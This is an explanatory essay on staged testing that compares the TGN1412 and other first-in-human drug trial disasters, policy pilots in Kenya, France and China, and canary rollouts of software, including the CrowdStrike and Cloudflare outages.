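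Later reviews disagree about the dose. Karakunnel and colleagues state that the men received the no-harm dose itself. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) gives the right dose but says the developers based it on the lowest active dose, which Sims's calculation contradicts. The Royal Statistical Society, drawing on the official British government inquiry led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, lists individual doses of 6.8 to 8.8 milligrams. Given the men's weights, that is 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

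According to the Royal Statistical Society's list, Parexel's staff began at 8:00 and gave an infusion every ten minutes, so the sixth man on the drug received his at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who later treated the men, reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion. The first therefore could not have begun before 8:50, when the fifth man received the drug. The ten-minute gaps were far too short for one man's reaction to warn staff before they dosed the next. The information sheet had told volunteers that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

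The drug had set off a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells flood the blood with signalling molecules that cause inflammation. After about four hours the men's blood pressure fell, and their temperatures then rose to around 40°C. As the trial plan required, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after the infusions, so doctors did not have the results as the men's condition worsened. One man needed a ventilator after 12 hours. At about 16 hours, doctors moved the other five to intensive care, fearing that they would deteriorate as quickly. All six survived, but one lost all his toes and most of his fingers (Brown, 2018, *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*).

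The reviewers had known that a cytokine storm was possible. The ethics committee had received a letter on TeGenero's headed paper that described the risk as low but said it could not be completely excluded. The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor had questioned the plan to dose all eight men in such quick succession. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that the MHRA's investigation found that the dose was correct and found no sign of contamination. But the agency did not comment on whether Parexel should have tested the drug on one volunteer at a time.

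### Why the monkeys did not react

TeGenero chose cynomolgus monkeys because the part of CD28 to which TGN1412 binds is identical in monkeys and people. But Brown explains that later laboratory work found CD28 on human *effector memory T cells*, which respond quickly to an infection the body has met before, and not on the same cells in monkeys. TGN1412 could therefore activate these powerful inflammatory cells in people but not in monkeys. This evidence comes from cells in the laboratory, although those cells released several of the same cytokines as the volunteers.

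NIBSC, the British laboratory that investigated the drug, an antibody, concluded that monkey studies could never have predicted the reaction, so giving the monkeys more of it would not have revealed the danger. Ordinary tests on human cells were also misleading, because the cells hardly responded when the antibody was dissolved in the liquid around them. When researchers later fixed the antibody to a surface, human cells released large amounts of cytokines, but monkey cells did not.

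Clues before the trial pointed to the need for more caution, though they did not show how violent the reaction would be. The Royal Statistical Society points out that most T cells carry CD28, so it was surprising that the drug should act mainly on the regulatory ones. TeGenero based its belief that it would on experiments in rodents, and the Society suggests that the failure to investigate this may have been the root cause of the accident. Attarwala lists a slight rise in the monkeys' cytokine levels among the warnings that should have led to more caution. *Non-Clinical Contribution to Clinical Trials during Lead Optimization Phase* (Martínez Muñoz, 2018) argues that the 2003 cell study should have carried more weight.

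The drug later returned to trials under the name TAB08. Its developers used an improved test on human cells and began with a dose 1,000 times lower. They saw no release of inflammatory cytokines, but a cytokine linked to regulatory T cells increased. The original idea may therefore have been sound at a dose the monkey studies could not have identified.

### Fialuridine and BIA 10-2474

TGN1412 caused harm within hours, but some drugs take much longer. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health tested fialuridine, an antiviral drug, on patients with hepatitis B. According to Attarwala, animals had tolerated doses 100 times higher than the patients received. A pilot study had treated 43 people for two or four weeks, and its initial results showed no sign of liver damage.

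In the thirteenth week of the phase 2 trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but patients continued to develop severe liver damage. Five people died, and two survived only because of liver transplants. The drug had probably become part of the DNA in the patients' mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, so it kept causing harm after the last dose.

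Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with a similar virus. For the first eight weeks the treatment seemed to work, because the amount of virus in their blood fell. From the twelfth week the animals lost weight and showed damage to their mitochondria. A longer animal study before the human trial could therefore have revealed the danger, but nobody had done one.

BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, harmed volunteers in a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Other companies' human trials of drugs in this class had raised no safety concerns. Karakunnel and colleagues report that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without apparent trouble. In the next part of the trial, six volunteers took 50 milligrams a day. After about five days, members of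 this group developed severe neurological symptoms, and one died.

Each daily dose was half the largest single dose that earlier volunteers had tolerated, but five of these doses added up to 250 milligrams. Researchers have not established the cause of the harm, but they suspect that the drug also blocked other enzymes in the brain. If that caused the harm, the good record of similar drugs was weak evidence that BIA 10-2474 was safe, because those drugs did not have the same effect. Reijntjes and colleagues add that the trial plan contained little information on how the drug acted and no explanation of how the company had calculated the no-harm level.

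### What staggered dosing can and cannot do

In *sentinel dosing*, researchers give a new drug or a new dose to one volunteer first and wait before they treat anyone else. If Parexel had waited two hours after the first man's infusion, it would have seen him react and could have spared the other five. But the first man would still have received the same dose and become just as ill. Only a lower dose could have protected him, and the developers would have had to rely more on tests in human cells than on tests in monkeys to choose one.

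One sentinel would have been enough in London because all six men reacted. If a drug harms only one person in six, a single sentinel will be unharmed five times out of six. The wait before dosing others must also be longer than the harm takes to appear, as the three cases show.

| Drug | When the harm appeared | What researchers had observed beforehand | What might have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
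| TGN1412 | 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion | Ten minutes between volunteers | Human cells exposed to antibody fixed to a surface |
| Fialuridine | Thirteenth week of treatment | Up to four weeks' treatment in 43 patients | More than 12 weeks' treatment in infected woodchucks |
| BIA 10-2474 | After about five days of repeated doses | Single doses of up to 100 mg | Possibly a fuller study of which enzymes it blocks |

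Staggering could also have reduced the number of casualties in the other two trials, but only with much longer gaps. In Rennes, one volunteer would have had to start about a week before the rest. In the fialuridine trial, the first patients would have had to start more than three months ahead, and nobody knew beforehand that the gap needed to be that long. Researchers need some understanding of how a drug might do harm to decide how long to wait. A stopping rule could not have saved all the fialuridine patients, because by the time the first of them fell ill, others had already taken a fatal amount.

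### How the rules changed

On 1 May 2006, within two months of the TGN1412 trial, the MHRA began requiring outside expert advice before it would approve the first human trial of any antibody, or of any other new molecule that acts on the immune system in a new way. The developers of six trials that had not yet begun agreed to suspend them in the meantime.

In its interim report, Duff's inquiry recommended that researchers give the first dose of such drugs to one person and leave enough time for a reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also suggested that patients might be more suitable than healthy volunteers when a drug affects the immune system. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) adds that the inquiry's final report advised developers to talk to the regulator before applying for permission.

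The Royal Statistical Society asked for more detail in the trial plan. It wanted developers to justify the size of each dose step and the time between dosing one volunteer and the next. It also wanted them to estimate in advance how many people would react badly at each dose, and to state how long they would wait for laboratory results. It said that any trial with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm should take place in a hospital with full intensive care.

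The EMA issued its first guideline on these risks in 2007. In Britain, the MHRA set up an accreditation scheme for phase 1 units in April 2008 on the inquiry's advice, and still runs it (MHRA, 2025). After the death in Rennes, the EMA revised its guideline to cover trials that combine several parts under one plan. Developers must now set a maximum exposure and a maximum length of treatment for each group, state which results would stop the trial, and review the data from one part before they begin the next.

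The new guideline puts more weight than the old one on understanding how a drug acts, which developers did not understand well enough in all three cases, but it does not require more animal studies. Developers also cannot use it to determine whether they understand enough. David Jones, an MHRA toxicologist, told the 2018 meeting that some developers still did not count an effect as harmful if it came from the drug's intended action. He thought this belief could lead to another tragedy. The TGN1412 reaction was an effect of that kind. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that Duff's group found no evidence of any cause other than the drug's action on its intended target.

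### After approval

A drug that passes phase 3 may still harm one patient in several thousand, and its manufacturer and the regulator will learn of the harm only from further studies or from reports by doctors and patients. Such reports work well when the drug causes an illness that doctors rarely see otherwise. They are much less useful when it makes a common illness more common, as the painkiller rofecoxib did.

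The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected against heart attacks, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group.

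A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. In the rofecoxib group, 46 people had a heart attack, a stroke or another illness caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 cases per 100 people a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

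Neither a more careful first dose nor a short trial would have exposed rofecoxib's cardiovascular harm, although Mallillin and colleagues include the drug among the failures that show the limits of scaling doses from animals by body weight. At the rates seen in APPROVe, a three-month trial with 1,000 people in each group would have about two cases on the placebo and four on the drug, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Individual doctors were no more likely to notice the harm, since many of the older people who take painkillers for arthritis would have had heart attacks anyway. To detect it, researchers had to follow a large group for years alongside a similar group who did not take the drug.

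## Policy pilots and the problem of scale

Like the researchers who studied rofecoxib, governments need a comparison group to learn whether a welfare rule or a teaching method works. But the effect of a policy can depend much more than a painkiller's on how many people receive it. A scheme that helps people find jobs may work well for its first thousand members and achieve little for a million, because they all compete for the same vacancies.

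### Testing a measure and rehearsing it

Officials use the word "pilot" for two exercises. Some pilots test whether a measure works before officials decide whether to adopt it. Others are rehearsals for a measure they have already decided to adopt, for instance to see whether staff understand the forms and payments arrive on time. A rehearsal can prevent a botched launch, but it shows only that staff can deliver the measure. An outsider who wants to know which kind a government is running can ask what result would make it drop the measure.

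In practice the two overlap. Of the 633 Chinese policy experiments that Wang and Yang (2021) studied in *Policy Experimentation in China*, about 31% began with a detailed timetable for national adoption. The government adopted 62% of the policies with a timetable nationwide, compared with 36% of those without one. So 38% of the pilots that looked like rehearsals for national adoption did not lead to it.

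A government can also expand a programme before its pilot has produced results. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised pilot of hiring extra teachers on short contracts, which Kenya's Ministry of Education began in June 2010. Four months into the pilot, under political pressure from outside the ministry, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, nearly one for every school. The researchers did not test the pupils until a year after that.

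### What random assignment adds

Suppose officials try a new teaching method in ten schools whose head teachers volunteer, and test scores rise. Heads keen enough to volunteer might have raised scores anyway, or schools across the country might have improved that year. If officials instead choose the schools by lot, then apart from the method, those schools differ from the rest only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in scores to expect from chance alone. A larger difference is good evidence that the method caused it.

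A randomized trial estimates a method's average effect in the participating schools, under trial conditions. Random assignment does not rule out that other schools are different, or that the method works differently once every school uses it.

### Six obstacles between a trial and a national policy

*From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) discusses six reasons why a measure that succeeds in a local trial may fail as national policy.

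*Market equilibrium effects* are changes in prices or wages that appear once a programme reaches a large part of a market. If a charity pays for a few hundred teenagers to finish secondary school, they may get better jobs than their neighbours. If a government pays for everyone, employers will have many more qualified applicants, and that advantage may shrink.

*Spillovers* are effects on people who did not receive the measure, and they can be good. For example, a child treated for intestinal worms stops passing them on, so untreated classmates benefit too. A trial that compares treated and untreated children within one school will therefore underestimate what treatment does. Bold and colleagues point out that governments have also expanded deworming successfully.

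*Political reactions* come from people who lose out from a measure and may fight it harder as it grows. According to research that Bold and colleagues cite, government supervisors at public clinics in India sabotaged a charity's scheme to monitor nurses' absences.

*Dependence on context* means the same measure has different effects in different places. From 2003, China's government let provinces deal directly with selected counties on public finance, bypassing the prefectures in between. Wang and Yang estimate that the economies of richer counties benefited and those of poorer counties did worse.

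*Site selection* becomes a problem when organisers choose places where the measure is likely to succeed. Wang and Yang mention Opower, an American company that encouraged households to save energy. The economist Hunt Allcott found that the sites in its early trials were a biased sample of the places where the company later operated.

*Implementation* also changes with scale, because a ministry cannot supervise thousands of schools as closely as a charity supervises fifty. The Indian education charity Pratham groups children by what they can read or calculate, rather than by age. When it moved the method into government schools, it first let teachers decide whether to regroup their pupils. The results were disappointing until it made regrouping mandatory.

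The economist John List has given a similar account with Omar Al-Ubaydli and Dana Suskind. In their view, a pilot gives misleading results if its participants or their situation are unrepresentative, and competition among researchers can make the bias worse. List also stresses a purely statistical cause, the *false positive*. Suppose researchers test 100 measures, of which only 10 work. If their trials detect 80% of the measures that work and give false positives for 5% of the rest, then on average 8 good measures and 4.5 useless ones will appear to succeed. More than a third of these apparent successes will then fail at full scale, even if scale itself makes no difference. A second trial of each apparent success would leave about 6.4 good measures and 0.2 useless ones.

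### The Kenyan contract teachers

Bold and colleagues tested the effect of implementation by randomly assigning different managers to schools. They sorted 192 government primary schools from all eight Kenyan provinces into groups of three similar schools. In each group, one school got no extra teacher, another got money to hire one under the supervision of World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity, and the third got the same under the Ministry of Education. The contracts and timetable were identical under both managers.

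Contract teachers had done well in earlier trials in western Kenya and India. They are cheap to employ. Most of those in the pilot earned $67 a month, compared with an average of $261 for permanent teachers. They also have a reason to work hard, because a school can replace them if they perform badly. The pilot ran for 17 months. The table gives test scores in standard deviations relative to the schools with no extra teacher.

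| | World Vision's schools | Ministry's schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the pilot | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Average score at the end | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Estimated effect, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average delay in paying teachers | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | almost 40% |

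A gain of 0.18 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The charity's teachers therefore achieved a useful improvement, while the ministry's apparently had no effect.

This contrast depends on the adjustment for earlier scores. On the final scores alone, the two groups of schools look almost the same. The ministry's schools started out ahead, and their lead was slightly smaller by the end. The researchers had assigned the schools by drawing coloured balls from bags, and none of the initial differences in test scores was statistically significant, so they reasonably treat the head start as chance and correct for it. But if the earlier tests were inaccurate in some schools, the correction would be misleading. The researchers looked for signs of this and found 8 suspicious questions out of 91, when chance alone would produce 4 or 5.

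The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ministry's effect runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, so it just includes the charity's result of 0.18. If the two managers were equally effective, a gap this large would arise about 9% of the time under one method of adjustment and 4% under another. The trial is good evidence that a change of manager can undo a programme's benefits, though weaker than the estimates of 0.18 and zero suggest on their own.

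The researchers point to both poor administration and politics. The ministry was slower to pay its teachers, and pupils learned less where pay was later. The teachers' union also objected to the 18,000 national hires, sued the government and called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made the 18,000 permanent civil servants. The deal did not cover the teachers in the pilot, but those working for the ministry were much more likely to believe that the union represented them. They may have concluded that they too would get permanent jobs however well they taught. Pupils improved less when their teachers felt represented by the union, but these are correlations from interviews with 111 teachers and cannot establish the direction of causation.

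Some versions of the programme seem to have worked even under the ministry. The researchers also varied the pay, the method of hiring and whether parents' committees were trained to oversee the teacher. The ministry's best result, a gain of 0.53, came from combining the higher salary, central hiring and trained committees. The government left out the training when it hired nationally. The closest combination in the pilot had an estimated effect of −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each of these combinations covered only four schools, so the figures are weak evidence, and the researchers have no data on how the 18,000 teachers performed. But the government had committed itself to one version before even this evidence was available.

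### Measuring displacement in France

A trial can detect some effects of scale if researchers deliberately vary the scale. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, which studied a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They wanted to know whether the programme created extra employment or merely helped some people get jobs that others would otherwise have got.

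For each of 235 local labour markets, such as a city, the researchers randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would receive the offer.

An invented example shows why both steps matter. Suppose 30% of job seekers find a stable job when there is no programme, and the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose also that people who receive help are always 10 percentage points more likely to find a stable job than those who do not.

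| Share offered help | Success rate with help | Success rate without help | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| 75% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | – | 30% |

The programme creates no jobs. The evidence is in the third column, where people without help do worse as more of their competitors receive it. Researchers who ran an ordinary trial in a single city would still find a gain of 10 points and might recommend the programme for everyone. To see the harm to unhelped people, they need to compare them across cities, including cities with no programme.

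The real programme was almost as futile as the invented one. Crépon and colleagues found that, after eight months, young people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The advantage did not last, and it seems to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who received no help, especially where jobs were scarce or where most of the competition came from other educated workers. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

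The method works only if most of the competition stays within the units being compared. If job seekers who received help take jobs from people in a neighbouring city, the comparison will miss part of the damage. It also cannot measure anything that affects all 235 markets equally, such as a tax rise to pay for a national programme, let alone effects that exist only at planetary scale.

### China's policy experiments

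Few governments have piloted as many policies as China's. Wang and Yang used 19,812 official documents to trace 633 Chinese policy experiments that began between 1980 and 2020. A ministry typically tries a policy in a few places and may extend it in several waves. The government then adopts it nationally or quietly lets it lapse. The commission that oversees many of the experiments instructs ministries to choose a balanced and representative set of sites.

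Chinese ministries have seldom chosen representative sites for policy experiments. In about 81% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than other places, and in about half of all experiments researchers could reject the hypothesis that the sites were representative. For example, the government first tried carbon trading in two provinces and five large cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, all among the most developed parts of the country. It adopted the policy nationally in 2021 after this single round of trials.

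The bias towards rich sites was slightly stronger for simple policies than for complicated ones, which suggests that safety was not the motive. A ministry might have good reason to start in a rich place, where capable officials could contain any trouble, just as drug developers start with healthy volunteers, but it should then have favoured rich sites most for complicated policies. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22% higher chance of promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, that ministry's experiments in the province rose by about 29%.

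Local leaders also tried unusually hard to make the pilots succeed. For each experiment, local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area. Other places did not increase their spending in the same way when the policy became national.

The central government could have allowed for biased sites and extra effort, but Wang and Yang find that it did so only in part. They looked at windfalls from land sales, which can make a local economy look healthier but have nothing to do with the quality of a policy. If a test site's land revenue doubled, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. They also estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74% smaller outside the test sites than within them. Biased sites and extra effort may not explain the whole drop, because a government that adopts the policies with the best results will also adopt some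 whose results were partly due to luck.

The county finance reform shows that staged trials can reveal problems, but slowly. Its first sites were much richer than average, and later waves brought in poorer counties, where the estimated effects were negative. Wang and Yang calculate that nationwide adoption would have had no net benefit, because losses in some counties would have offset gains in others. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the reform nationally. By then 1,246 counties had taken part, so the pilot itself had exposed many people to a policy that harmed some of them.

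These figures come from a working paper. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025) supports the same three main findings: pilots ran at favourable sites, they received extra effort, and the central government did not fully correct for either advantage.

Pilot sites assigned by Beijing were more representative than those that volunteered. However, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) mapped millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that a turn towards central control after 2013 had reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. Local officials who are free to adapt a policy may find a better version of it, but they can also use that freedom to make the results look better than they are.

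### How pilots can allow for scale

Skipping the pilot does not make a national policy safer. The government still faces all six obstacles, but with the whole population exposed. The practical question is how much of the problem better pilots can remove.

Pratham's experience is the best argument for repeating trials. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How to scale up a pilot program*, the charity tested its revised method in 400 schools in the 2012–2013 school year. Half of the schools used the method, and this time pupils benefited. Where teachers still found it hard to adopt, Pratham sent volunteers to run "learning camps" inside the schools. Reaching a version that could work on a large scale took five randomised trials over several years. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in *Scaling up an evaluated pilot* that this teaching approach has since helped more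 than 60 million students in India and Africa.

J-PAL also describes an Indonesian trial of identity cards for households entitled to subsidised rice. The cards helped households obtain the subsidy, and they helped more when officials printed the price on them and published the list of eligible households. The government then introduced cards for several social programmes, and J-PAL puts the number of people with improved access at 65 million. Such figures mainly measure how far a programme spread and do not show whether each person gained as much as people did in the trial.

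Pilots can also avoid some obstacles through their design. The table pairs each obstacle with a design that could reveal it.

| Obstacle | Design that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Market equilibrium effects | Vary the share of people who receive the measure across whole markets |
| Spillovers | Measure people who did not receive it, including some in places with no programme |
| Political reactions | Let the government run the pilot openly as a step towards national policy |
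| Dependence on context | Repeat the trial in different kinds of place |
| Selection of sites | Draw sites at random from a national list |
| Implementation | Have the future provider run it with its ordinary staff and budget |

Site selection is not always biased. Wang and Yang cite research that found little site-selection bias in trials of microcredit and cash transfers by J-PAL and a similar organisation.

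However, randomising larger units makes a trial with the same number of people less likely to detect a real effect. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so testing a second pupil there gives researchers less new information than testing one elsewhere. In the Kenyan trial, about a third of the variation in scores lay between schools. By a standard formula, its 8,812 pupils in 188 schools provided roughly as much information as 550 independently sampled pupils would have. The trial therefore had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18 under either manager. Researchers who randomise whole cities to capture effects of scale face the same problem unless they can find enough cities.

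Political reactions are the hardest to trigger in a pilot, because opponents have little reason to fight a program they expect to stay small. The researchers in Kenya saw how the union would respond only because the government had started hiring nationally before the pilot ended.

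## Staged rollout of software and AI models

A software company can try a change on a few thousand machines and have results within hours, whereas governments often wait years for the results of a pilot. It can also randomise easily, by sending one request in twenty to the new version and the rest to the old one. A company that updates its software continuously may run such an experiment twenty times a day.

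Companies have good reason to release changes in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to changes in programs or settings. Google's engineers test each change before release, but a test environment never matches the real service exactly, so some faults still reach customers.

### How a staged rollout works

Engineers call the first machines to receive a new version the *canary*, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The machines that keep the old version are the control group. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If the canary handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This protects users, but the fault is also easy to overlook because an extra 1% may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Engineers therefore count errors separately for each group, which shows a failure rate of 20%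 in the canary and almost zero in the control group.

The control group also helps engineers avoid mistaking a coincidence for an effect of the new version. Without one, if they replaced the old version everywhere on a Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, they might blame the new version for a difference between weekday and weekend customers.

Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes the stages that the company uses for Azure, its cloud computing service.

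| Stage | Who or what is exposed | Faults it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test environment | No customers, only simulated work | Components that do not work together |
| Canary regions | Microsoft's own services, several outside companies' services and a few invited customers | Problems in realistic use |
| Pilot phase | A small part of the public service, with more varied hardware | Problems with particular kinds of machine |
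| Wider rollout | One region, then the region that holds its backup copies, then others | Whatever the earlier stages missed |

Between stages, engineers leave the change running for a *bake time*. Microsoft does this because demand varies during the day, with office workers arriving in the morning and gamers in the evening. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's usual waits: at least one hour after the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after later ones. Amazon may also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that a period of low use does not count as a success. But if one request in 2,000 fails, 100 requests will show no failures 95% of the time.

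Companies also need a rule for when to stop a rollout. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises engineers to halt at once when an alert shows a problem affecting users, and to continue only if every indicator stays normal throughout the bake time. Amazon's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, written for its cloud customers, recommends using software that automatically restores the previous version when it detects conditions engineers chose in advance. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to redefine a fault as acceptable after it appears, as NASA did with cracked turbine blades.

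### Choosing what to measure

Google recommends using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, and choosing ones that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. A rise in processor use, by contrast, may not harm users.

More measures also mean more false alarms. If each of 12 independent measures gives a false alarm on 5% of good releases, 46% of good releases will set off at least one. Engineers will probably start to ignore the alarms. Loosening the limits would reduce false alarms but let more bad releases through. Google suggests starting with a very small canary and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then adding subtler measures as the canary grows.

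Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Even a perfect canary could not prevent incidents caused by something other than a release, such as a power cut.

### The chance of missing a fault

If a fault affects one machine in 2,000 and machines fail independently, the formula for rare side effects in drug trials gives the chance that a first group shows no failures.

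| Machines in first group | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

A very small first group can therefore lead to more failures overall. Suppose the company has a million machines and stops the update if any machine in the first group fails, but otherwise updates them all. With a first group of 1,000, it should expect about 300 failures in total, because it will usually miss the fault and go on to cause about 500. A first group of 10,000 reduces the expected total to about eight.

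These figures are optimistic because machines also crash for other reasons. Suppose one in 1,000 would crash during the trial anyway. A group of 10,000 would then have about 10 crashes without the fault and 15 with it. If engineers stop the rollout at 16 or more crashes, they will halt about 5% of sound releases but catch the fault only 43% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time with the same rate of false alarms, they would need about 54,000 machines. (This assumes that the control group is large enough to establish the ordinary crash rate.)

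Engineers can reduce that number if they can tell one kind of crash from another. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* describes Gandalf, a monitoring system for Azure that derives a signature for each kind of failure. If the fault's signature never appeared before the update, engineers can distinguish it from ordinary crashes, and they again need only about 6,000 machines.

### Slow faults and shared causes

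The calculation assumes that the fault appears during the trial. Suppose an update slowly uses up a computer's memory and crashes it after five days. A one-day bake time is too short to reveal the fault, however many machines are in the first group. If the company releases the update in five stages a day apart, every machine will have it before the first one crashes.

Microsoft reports that some faults in Azure appear only several days after a change. Gandalf therefore runs two analyses, a quick one covering the hour before and after each machine's update and a slower one that usually covers 30 days. When tracing a new failure, it gives more weight to recent changes. That is usually sensible, but it makes faults that take days to appear harder to trace.

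A single cause can also make many machines fail. Suppose 2,000 companies own equal numbers of machines, and an update crashes every machine at the one company that uses an unusual setting. The fault still affects one machine in 2,000, but a first group of 10,000 machines from ten companies has a 99.5% chance of missing it, compared with 0.7% when failures are independent. The effective sample is ten companies, much as clustering reduced the effective sample in the Kenyan schools trial. Adding machines from the same ten companies would not help, so Azure's pilot phase adds different kinds of hardware as well as more machines.

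Some faults spread from the canary to the control group through a resource they share. If both use the same database and the new version overloads it, requests will fail in both groups and the comparison will show little difference. *Canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's automated service checks only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. Google therefore advises engineers to also set absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

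An update may also cause a shared database no trouble until most machines have it. Suppose each updated machine puts 10% more load on a database that can handle only 5% more in total. Updating 1% of the machines adds just 0.1% to the load, and the database doesn't reach its limit until half of them have the update. A small pilot of a job scheme can fail to reveal competition for vacancies in the same way.

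### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

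According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not stage the release of Rapid Response Content, the data files that specify which suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for. For these files, it relied on earlier tests and on a checking program called the Content Validator.

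CrowdStrike wanted to send these files quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. Adam Meyers, a company executive, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that speed was of "paramount" importance in cybersecurity (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). But the 19 July update was a routine one to gather information about possible new kinds of attack, so it could probably have waited a few hours.

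CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. This did no harm as long as rules accepted any value in the last field, because Falcon then did not look for the missing value. CrowdStrike's test cases and the four rules it released in March and April all accepted any value there. On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. When Falcon tried to check that field, it read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. The Content Validator had approved the rule because it, too, was written to expect 21 values from Falcon.

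The company cited the four earlier successful releases as one reason it trusted the July update. They were good evidence that Falcon could handle the kinds of rules it had already received, but Falcon had never used the last field, so they provided no evidence about it.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update. Even if the update had crashed only half the machines that received it, the chance of seeing no crashes in a first group of ten would have been about 1 in 1,000. CrowdStrike now releases updates of this kind to successively larger groups, waits after each one, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

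CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many computers that already had the file could not download the replacement. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early, and an affected machine could crash again before it could download the new file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart their machines, preferably with a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If a machine crashed again, someone had to remove the file by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

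CrowdStrike rolled back its distribution system in just over an hour, but restoring its customers' machines took days. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

### A change that reached Cloudflare's whole network

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, an outage lasting roughly 25 minutes affected about 28% of the web traffic it served. The company's engineers had been trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw (Cloudflare, 2025).

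Cloudflare's engineers used a gradual rollout to increase the amount of data that the company's firewall could inspect in each request. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off, using a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The new setting exposed a programming error that had gone undetected for years in an older part of the network, and affected websites began returning error messages.

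The engineers had used an emergency switch designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. They followed the established procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on this kind of rule. The safety device itself caused the outage, and the error was in a combination that past use had not covered, as at CrowdStrike.

Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Even a five-minute first stage would therefore probably have exposed the error, if engineers had compared the updated servers with the others. That weakens the case for sending security changes everywhere at once, because few emergencies are too urgent to wait five minutes. Microsoft also allows itself to skip stages in Azure to fix an extremely serious vulnerability, but says such exceptions are very rare.

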